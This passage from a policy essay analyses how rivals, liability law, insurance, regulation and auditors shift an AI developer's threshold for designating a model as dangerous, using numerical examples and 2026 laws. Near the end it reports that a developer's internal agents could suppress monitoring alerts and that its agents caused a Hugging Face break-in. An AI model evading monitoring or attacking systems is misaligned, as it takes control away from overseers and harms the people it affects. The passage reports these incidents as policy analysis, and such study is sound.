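OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this drift but still allows much of it. If OpenAI's filters stopped 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still keep that promise. OpenAI also promises not to increase overall risk meaningfully, which is a stronger protection, but it decides for itself what counts as meaningful. Anthropic partly addresses the drift by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute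 risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

A fixed baseline works better for classification. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example baseline for its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore doesn't change whether a model meets either threshold. Under a test like Meta's "uniquely enable", if two companies released identical models a week apart, the first might count as dangerous and the second as harmless.

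A rival's model may affect how a developer should respond to a capability, but it is not evidence that the developer's own model lacks that capability. If two companies trained similar models by similar methods and one turned out to be good at hacking, the other probably is too. A developer that clears its model because a rival will release a similar one is knowingly failing to designate a dangerous model. If it also reports that the model isn't dangerous, hospitals and governments lose a warning they could have used, and people may not think to reassess the model if the rival later withdraws its own. The developer could instead record the capability and explain why it chose a lighter safeguard, such as a narrow filter.

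### When restraint could make things worse

The best defence of the argument is that restraint may do more harm than good. Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more enthusiastically. Williams meant this as an objection to judging acts only by their consequences, because George may have good reason not to build weapons himself. But a careful AI company can defend continuing to compete in the same way that George could defend taking the job.

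In the running example with 90% displacement, designation prevents $2 billion of harm. If designation also drove customers and researchers to a careless rival, and the rival's models caused more than $2 billion of additional harm as a result, designation would leave society worse off even if the developer were certain that the capability was present. Only this version of the argument could justify refusing to restrict a model no matter how dangerous it was. The claim that restraint would prevent little harm can't justify that if the harm it would prevent is still worth preventing.

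The writer Scott Alexander makes a version of this defence in *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, much of the hope for a good outcome rests on having companies that take safety seriously, and a campaign that persuades only those companies to stop would remove them. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

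Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. A company could announce a pause, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume training if no rival paused too. That would limit how much of its lead it lost and test whether its rivals would go ahead regardless. But Irving warns that companies may find a conditional pause no easier to agree to than a simple one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which they seldom do.

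This dispute is about stopping AI development, and most designations burden a company far less than that would. A filter or a few months of restricted access is unlikely to let a rival take over the industry. Anthropic was still winning the race in September after holding back Mythos, according to one of its critics. This is only one case, and a company with a smaller lead might have lost it, but it suggests that the defence is weaker for an ordinary designation than for an indefinite pause.

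Developers sometimes treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed when it isn't. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on other companies copying good practices. Suppose that designating the model in the running example gave the rival a 10% chance of restricting its own. That would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm if the capability is present, at an expected cost of $20 million, and society's threshold would fall from 10% to 5.8%. A filter is fairly cheap, so rivals might copy it even if they copy only cheap practices. Amodei also thinks a company that isn't in the lead can still get others to improve their practices to some extent.

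The defence also requires the developer to be more careful than whoever would replace it. Each leading company may believe it is the most careful, but most of them must be wrong. Outsiders can judge the claim only by what the company does differently, such as the tests it runs and the safeguards it keeps when rivals have none. A company that drops those safeguards to stay ahead loses its reason for thinking the world is safer with it in the lead.

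## How liability changes the threshold

If a developer has to pay damages for a missed capability, it bears a cost for harm to strangers, whatever its rivals do. In the formula, damages raise b, the developer's share of the averted harm, and a larger b lowers the threshold.

In the running example, designation costs the developer $100 million and a miss costs it $400 million, so its threshold is 25%. If courts made it pay for all $20 billion of harm from a miss, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. That is below society's threshold of 1%, because the developer would pay for all of the harm but only half of the designation cost. Users and others would bear the other half, and they can rarely sue a company for being too careful.

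A real developer would expect to pay much less than the full cost of the harm. Suppose it can pay at most $5 billion and courts hold it liable half the time. It then expects to pay $2.5 billion for a miss, so its threshold is 4%.

| What the developer expects to lose from a miss | b | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million (no damages) | 0.02 | 25% |
| $2.5 billion | 0.125 | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 1% |
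| $20 billion (full liability) | 1 | 0.5% |

The last three rows count only damages. Adding the original $400 million would lower the 4% to about 3.4% and barely change the others.

The developer's threshold matches society's when a equals b, which here means the developer expects to pay for half of the harm. A court has no reason to aim for half, and the share that would make the thresholds match changes with the market. In the earlier example with a rival, designation costs the developer $300 million but society only $150 million, so a is 2. Even with full liability, the developer's threshold would be 1.5%, twice society's 0.75%.

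Damages well below the full harm can still give a developer a strong reason to test. Without damages, the original test in the running example is worth only $2.5 million to the developer. If the developer expects to lose $2.5 billion from a miss, the same test is worth $61.5 million, so the developer would pay $10 million to run it.

### What a claimant has to prove

A hospital that sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. Under strict liability, the hospital doesn't have to show carelessness. As Landes explains in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, acting reasonably is a defence to a negligence claim but not to a strict liability claim.

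American law applies strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. A product claim still requires proof of a defect, and American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was reasonably available. A claim about a missed capability can therefore still involve much of the argument about whether the defendant was careless.

The negligence standard is closely related to society's threshold. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If the precaution is designating the model, this is the rule p × H > D. A court that applied the rule perfectly would find a developer negligent for clearing a model when p is above 1%, but not when it is below. A developer facing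 full damages would then have a threshold of 1%, compared with 0.5% under strict liability.

The court would have to count users' losses as part of the burden. If it counted only the developer's $100 million, it would find the developer careless whenever the probability of the capability was above 0.5%. Years later, and knowing that an attack had happened, it would also have to estimate how likely the capability had seemed at the time. Jurors who have heard from injured patients may find it hard to believe that 0.8% was a reasonable risk. Under strict liability, the court would not need that estimate, because it would only have to measure the harm and decide what caused it.

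### When a criminal misused the model

Both kinds of claim require proof of causation, which is the hardest part when a criminal carried out the attack. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's conduct. Suppose 30 of every 100 attackers would succeed without the model and 50 succeed with it. Of the 50 successful attacks, 20, or 40%, would have failed without the model. No victim can show that the attack on them would probably have failed without it, so the developer pays nothing. If only 20 attackers would have succeeded without the model, the figure would be 60%, and the developer would owe damages to all 50 victims.

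Small changes in the evidence can therefore move the developer from paying nothing to paying for more harm than its model caused. In the first case, awarding each victim 40% of their loss would make the developer's total payment equal the harm its model caused, but courts do this only in limited circumstances, such as some claims over a missed medical diagnosis.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, weakens the argument, also open to the developer, that the criminal's choice relieves it of responsibility. It says that a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A missed hacking capability fits this description well, because criminal use is the reason developers test for it. But many American courts won't award negligence damages to strangers for purely financial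 losses, so a patient whose treatment failed during the attack may have a better claim than the hospital that lost revenue.

Sometimes nobody can tell which company's model the attacker used. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken couldn't identify the manufacturer. The court let them recover from the manufacturers according to market share. Those companies all sold the same drug, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. Dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer with many customers pay for harm caused by a careless one with few, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

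### Developers that can't pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity, because it ignores the part of any harm that exceeds its assets.

In the running example, if courts always found the developer liable, its threshold would stay at or below society's 1% as long as it could pay at least $10 billion. With less than that, strict liability and negligence would give the same threshold, which would rise as the company's assets shrank. But designation is a yes-or-no decision, and Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability for companies with limited assets when they can choose how much care to take. A little more care only slightly reduces the chance of having to pay under strict liability, while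 enough care removes the obligation altogether under negligence, so even a company with limited assets may find it worthwhile.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. If an AI system caused a harm that its developer could afford to compensate but that might easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk, so the developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance.

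An earlier version of the running example had a 99% chance that a missed capability would cause $10 billion of harm and a 1% chance that it would cause $1 trillion. Suppose the developer can pay up to $50 billion and courts hold it liable half the time. It can pay for all of the smaller harm but only 5% of the larger one. It expects to pay $5.2 billion for a miss, so its threshold is 1.9%. Adding $9.6 billion of punitive damages whenever courts hold it liable for the smaller harm would raise the expected payment to about $10 billion and lower the threshold to 1%.

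Punitive damages would change nothing for a developer with only $5 billion, because compensation for the $10 billion harm would already take everything it had. Weil's method also depends on smaller warnings, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and a catastrophe may come without one. American law restricts punitive damages too. They usually require recklessness or malice, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution would seldom allow more than nine times the compensation. If a near miss caused $10 million of harm, that ratio would usually limit the punitive award to about $90 million, far too little to represent a trillion-dollar risk.

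A court would also have to estimate how close the near miss came to catastrophe, and large awards would give developers another reason not to look for victims in their records. Even so, Weil's proposal addresses a problem that ordinary damages can't solve, since nobody can collect a trillion dollars from a company after a catastrophe.

### What insurance covers in 2026

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but its effect on the threshold depends on how the insurer sets the price. If a policy covered all damages for a fixed premium, the developer would again lose only $400 million from a miss, and its threshold would return to 25%. If the insurer instead examined each model and expected to pay $2.5 billion for a miss, it would charge about $125 million more to cover the release of a model with a 5% chance of the capability, so designating the model for $100 million would be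 cheaper.

Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium covers harm it could otherwise avoid paying for. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory, but that requires an insurer willing to sell it.

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is a quarter of one percent of the harm in the running example. Insurers specialising in AI estimated the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the big companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s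 IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Ordinary business insurance policies are also becoming narrower. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts much of the standard wording for American policies, released its first generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to a count in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through professional liability policies too.

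Some cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that their policies cover AI-related break-ins. The hospital may therefore be able to claim on its own policy for an attack that the developer's general liability policy excludes. But Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. A missed capability in a popular model could easily cause such an event. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims arising from one AI provider's mistake.

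Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a partial precedent, combining compulsory insurance for American nuclear operators with a limit on their liability. Government cover would help victims get paid, but if developers received it free, taxpayers would pay for the harm and the developer's b would fall again. A smaller insurance policy can still make a developer more careful if the insurer tests the model before setting a price, a process Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit.

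### A written designation as evidence

A lawyer suing for the hospital would look for a document in which the developer's own staff said the model could hack. In a negligence case, that document would help show that the developer could foresee the attack, and it could also support punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a badly burned passenger used Ford's crash tests to help show that the company had known the Pinto's fuel system was dangerous and sold the car anyway.

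Designating a model and then applying strong safeguards is good evidence of care, so a developer that does both faces less legal risk from its own records. The risk is greater if the developer records a doubt and then releases the model on ordinary terms. Suppose its testers record a 3% chance that the model has the capability, and the company clears the model because its threshold is 4%. If an attack follows, a jury will read the 3% as a warning that executives ignored.

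Liability makes reporting a probability, as Jeffrey suggested, riskier for the company that employs the scientists. Executives might respond by asking testers not to write down probabilities, or by having lawyers edit "could help a novice attack a hospital" into "shows some uplift on certain tasks". Vague wording also makes it harder for the executives themselves to understand the danger. The prospect of a damaging record may give some developers another reason not to test.

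Not testing is a poor defence in a negligence case, because courts consider what a careful developer should have known as well as what the defendant did know. Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid records, because claimants don't have to prove knowledge. A damaging document could still increase punitive damages, however. Lawmakers could also keep some safety records out of court, as the US did in 2005 when it gave legal protection to certain reports that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. Similar protection for AI developers might encourage franker testing, but it would deprive victims of evidence that often only the developer has.

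### Excess caution and defensive medicine

A decider who is liable only for misses can become too cautious. Doctors are the usual example, because patients may sue over a missed tumour but seldom sue over an unnecessary scan. Ordering tests or avoiding risky patients mainly to prevent lawsuits is called defensive medicine.

In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania specialists said they practised defensive medicine. But the survey took place during a dispute over malpractice costs, when doctors had a reason to emphasise the problem. Studies of doctors' behaviour have found smaller effects. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) found that laws directly limiting doctors' liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American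 military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

However, Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman (2017) found that in nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, Medicare spending on hospitals didn't fall and spending on doctors rose by about 4%. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2010) estimated that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion in 2008, about 2% of health spending. The effect is probably real in some settings but far smaller than the 93% figure suggests.

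The comparison with doctors also only partly applies to designation. A doctor pays almost nothing for an unnecessary scan and may even earn money from it, so even a small fear of lawsuits can lead the doctor to order one. The developer in the running example pays half of the designation cost, and it becomes too cautious only if it expects to pay more than $10 billion for a miss.

Filters are more like the doctor's scan, because a developer may lose very little when a subscriber's question goes to a weaker model. The narrow filter in the earlier example halved the harm and was worth using above a probability of 0.2%. If the developer bears only $1 million of the filter's $20 million cost and expects to pay $2.5 billion for a miss, it will use the filter above 0.08%. The same liability can therefore make a developer too willing to filter users' questions while it remains too reluctant to designate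 models.

Displacement can produce a much larger excess. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, society's threshold is 10%. If a court charged the developer for all $20 billion, the developer's threshold would still be 0.5%. Reducing the damages to reflect the rival's model would fix this, but it would also let two careless developers each use the other as an excuse, as in Parfit's case of the two shooters.

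### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness, although the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules address one of the main problems in the hospital case, which is that the developer holds the records.

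A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer that tested too little can't rely on this defence. GPT-4 Turbo's testers, for example, could hardly have argued that its hacking skill was undiscoverable once another team had found it with better scaffolding.

The directive helps patients more than hospitals. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as death, injury or damage to personal property, so the hospital would have to rely on national law to recover its own repair costs. A third party's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a court would first have to decide whether a model that helps a hacker is defective. The old rules generally still apply to models that went on sale before the cut-off. The European Commission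 also proposed a separate law to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

American claims depend mostly on state law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025, and that December the estate of a woman killed by her son sued the company for allegedly reinforcing his delusions. The evidence in these cases includes long conversations between a known user and a known chatbot. A hospital attacked by an unidentified hacker would have no comparable evidence. That problem also doesn't arise in the September 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage.

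The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a bill, since signed into law, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't settle who pays when a person deliberately misuses a model.

Several proposals in Congress would raise b. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties were pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws, so its overall effect on b would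 depend on which state claims survived.

The New Jersey bill that Landes describes would go further than a duty of care by making a chatbot provider liable for injuries to users even if it had "exercised all reasonable care". But the quoted provision covers injury "to a user", so it would do little for a patient harmed by someone else's use of a model.

### Shields for certified developers

Other proposals would lower b for developers that meet a safety standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests letting developers choose to have a government-authorised private body check whether they meet a heightened standard of care. Those that do would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

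California's SB 813 began with a broader version of this idea. The March 2025 version would have given complete protection from injury and property damage claims over a certified model, except for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). After criticism, the bill's author agreed to replace this protection with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. By July 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

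The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 doesn't shield developers from liability. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning of the clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the claimant if it found a weakness that the developer then ignored.

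The best argument for a shield is that damages do little to deter harms that would bankrupt the company anyway. Giving up some of that deterrent may be worthwhile if an expert body checks the model before anyone gets hurt. Ball also argues that several private bodies could try different approaches and adapt faster than a government regulator. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, compared the certifiers to the bodies that set accounting standards. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become a certifier under the original bill. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

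The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes the reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. Because the original immunity excluded only intentional misconduct, a company using a certified model would be safer in court if it had never examined the model closely. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider compliance with a good standard, so immunity mainly helps developers when the standard is inadequate.

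Another weakness of a voluntary shield is that, in a simple version of the running example, it can raise the developer's threshold but not lower it. Suppose an uncertified developer has a threshold of 4%, and a strict certifier requires designation above 1%. If a model has a 2% chance of the capability, releasing it uncertified costs the developer an expected $50 million and designating it costs $100 million, so the developer does better by declining certification. If a lax certifier requires designation only above 10%, the developer will accept the shield and clear models that it would otherwise have designated.

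Ball's proposal to regulate the whole company instead of each model could solve this. If a developer that refused to designate one model lost its protection for all the others, and that protection was worth more than $50 million, it would designate the 2% model. A certifier could also insist on better testing than the developer would choose. Both benefits depend on the certifier being willing to lose a client. SB 813 forbids auditors who want the state's special designation to accept payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

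## How regulation changes the threshold

Regulators can require tests, audits and reports before a release, and can fine a developer that skips them even if nobody is hurt or sues. But a rule that makes designation more expensive may lead a developer to designate fewer dangerous models than it would have without the rule.

Suppose a law makes developers commission audits, tighten security and file regular reports for every model they designate, at a cost of $60 million per model. In the running example, designation already costs the developer $100 million and a missed capability costs it $400 million. The law raises the cost of designation to $160 million, so the developer's threshold rises from 25% to 40%.

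The change matters most after a positive test, which leaves a 29.6% chance that the model has the capability. Under the law, the developer clears a model it would otherwise have designated, because it expects to lose only about $118.5 million by doing so. Society's average loss rises from $227 million per model to $1 billion, the same as if nobody had run the test. Duties costing $19 million would be enough to have this effect.

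The duties may be sensible. At a 29.6% chance of danger, $60 million of extra precautions would be worth the money if they prevented just over $200 million of harm from a capable model, about 1% of the harm in the example. But the duties prevent no harm if they deter the developer from making the designation that triggers them.

A law like this penalises candour. If two developers had identical models and test results, the one that acknowledged the danger would pay $60 million more. This would conflict with the proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that AI policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies.

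Lawmakers could balance the duties with a penalty for missed capabilities. If the developer expected to pay $240 million in penalties for a miss, its total loss per miss would be $640 million and its threshold would return to 25%. An expected penalty of about $140 million would be enough to make it designate the model after a positive test. The actual fine would have to be larger, because regulators won't discover every miss. If they discovered one in ten, an expected penalty of $240 million would require a fine of $2.4 billion.

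The penalty restores the developer's threshold but does little to encourage testing. With both the duties and the penalty in place, the original test is worth $4 million to the developer, so the developer would still refuse to pay $10 million for it.

### Other ways to trigger the duties

A law can avoid penalising developers for candour by applying its duties to every large model or every large developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. If a developer has to pay the $60 million whether or not it designates the model, the duties no longer affect its decision, and the developer's threshold stays at 25%.

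The disadvantage is that covering all 1,000 models in the earlier example would cost developers $60 billion, $57 billion of it for harmless models. Applying the duties only to the 135 models that tested positive would cost $8.1 billion. Training compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because a model can become much better at hacking without further training, as GPT-4 Turbo did with better scaffolding.

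It therefore makes sense to require cheap duties, such as testing, for every large model and to reserve expensive safeguards for dangerous ones. The developer in the example would have to run the $10 million test that it would otherwise skip, and society would gain $773 million on average as long as the developer acted on the result. But if the developer's own conclusion determines whether the expensive safeguards apply, the developer still has a financial reason to conclude that its model isn't dangerous.

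Lawmakers can have an outside body, rather than the developer, classify the model. The developer's threshold then no longer determines the classification, although the developer may still control most of the evidence. Officials also have their own reasons to prefer false positives to false negatives, or the reverse.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Most of its duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new advanced model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

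SB 53 covers companies based on their size, but each company decides for itself whether a model is dangerous and what safeguards to promise. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Classifying a model as High capability as a precaution can create legal risk for the developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If OpenAI was unsure about a model, called it High to be safe, and released it with safeguards that California's attorney general considered too weak, the attorney general could argue that the company had broken its own framework. If OpenAI had classified the model below High on the same evidence, the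 framework would not have required those safeguards.

SB 53 partly offsets this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its model is dangerous can't safely tell the public otherwise. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose testers stopped too early might well qualify, so the law works better against lying than against inadequate testing.

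Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 34% overall, and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment worded this way. But SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, which at least makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly.

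New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. This prohibition would have lowered the developer's threshold because it would have applied however the developer had classified the model. The final version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and OpenAI wants a similar national framework, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

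The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold that it considers just as risky. These provisions let officials correct some of the threshold's false positives and false negatives.

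A developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice also has to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what such a framework might contain, sorts models into risk tiers. One tier covers models that can solve half of the hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer would need strong security against theft. Before releasing it, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities.

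A model's size determines whether a European developer has to assess the danger, but the developer does the assessment and chooses the tier. The sample also exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is classified as at least as safe as an existing one, so the developer can avoid the evaluation that might show the classification is wrong. The Commission can limit this problem because the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

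| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who classifies the model's capability** | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| **What a designation triggers** | Safeguards promised in the developer's framework | Safeguards promised in the developer's framework | Safeguards for that risk tier |
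| **What regulators can penalise** | Missing reports, false statements, breaking the framework | Missing reports, false statements | Breaking the Act's duties, giving misleading information, refusing access |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws penalises a missed capability as such. A developer that followed its framework, tested properly and still missed something would probably owe nothing.

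### Fines and the revenue at stake

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes, so the fine would have almost no effect on its finances. In the example with $60 million of duties, a $1 million fine that was certain to follow a miss would lower the developer's threshold from 40% to 39.9%. New York's maximum of $3 million would lower it to 39.7%. A regulator that found many violations could collect more, but it would need 240 violations at California's maximum to reach $240 million.

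The European maximum is much larger. For the same company, 3% of revenue is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of sales. If the developer saw a 20% chance of paying the full amount after a miss, it would expect to pay $240 million, and its threshold would return to 25%. At a 10% chance, its threshold would be about 31%, just high enough for it to clear the model after a positive test. The effect of the European law therefore depends heavily on how often the Commission finds a breach and whether its fines come close to the maximum.

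Bad publicity gives developers a reason to obey beyond the fine itself. A fine for breaking a safety promise would make headlines, and customers and investors might care more about the headlines than about $1 million. SB 53 also makes developers publish information that journalists and rival companies can check. But a violation brings bad publicity only if somebody notices it, which is difficult when the developer holds the records.

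California has also turned to older laws that apply to any business. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a total of $240 million would require at least 96,000 violations. A case could reach that count because California courts have sometimes treated each misled customer as a separate violation.

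Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the practices he considers risky. Taking back profits would add only a limited deterrent in the running example without extra duties, where the developer saves $100 million by clearing the model. If a court took that money back after every miss, the developer's threshold would fall only from 25% to 20%, because the developer would still keep the money whenever the model turned out to be harmless.

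The lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press says Bonta cited the company's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accused OpenAI of lacking transparency. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

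Bonta could hardly ignore public evidence, but other companies will see that a candid report can be used in a complaint, and some may publish less. Courts and regulators could reduce this effect by penalizing companies less when they promptly report their own failures and more when they hide them.

### What an outside evaluator can lose

A developer's conclusion is more credible if someone else has checked it, but an evaluator has incentives too. Suppose an evaluator expects to lose $1 million of future work if it tells a client to designate a model, and $4 million from damage to its reputation if it clears a model that proves dangerous. Its threshold is then 25%, the same as the developer's in the running example. Hiring it would add expertise but wouldn't lead to a more cautious decision on the same evidence.

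Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain every bad rating.

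AI evaluators may be under more pressure than rating agencies were, because there are only a few leading developers and an evaluator that loses one loses much of its market. Investors also eventually learned whether a bond had defaulted, but when an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the mistake may never be discovered.

More than 100 researchers and other signatories addressed these conflicts in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full control of what they publish. They also say the developer shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. These conditions would prevent the most blatant pressure, but a developer that pays a fixed fee can still decline to renew the contract.

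An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in that group reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

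Rechecking matters because independence can create the opposite bias. If an evaluator keeps its contract whatever it finds, and loses reputation only when it misses something, its best strategy is to recommend designating everything. A second team could rerun some of the tests and expose false alarms as well as misses. Rechecking capability tests would be harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because failed attempts to elicit a capability can't fully prove that it is absent.

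California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report their misconduct. The registry could expose auditors who repeatedly approve bad work, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing who audits them. The voluntary audits under SB 813 have the same weakness.

### Evaluators inside the companies

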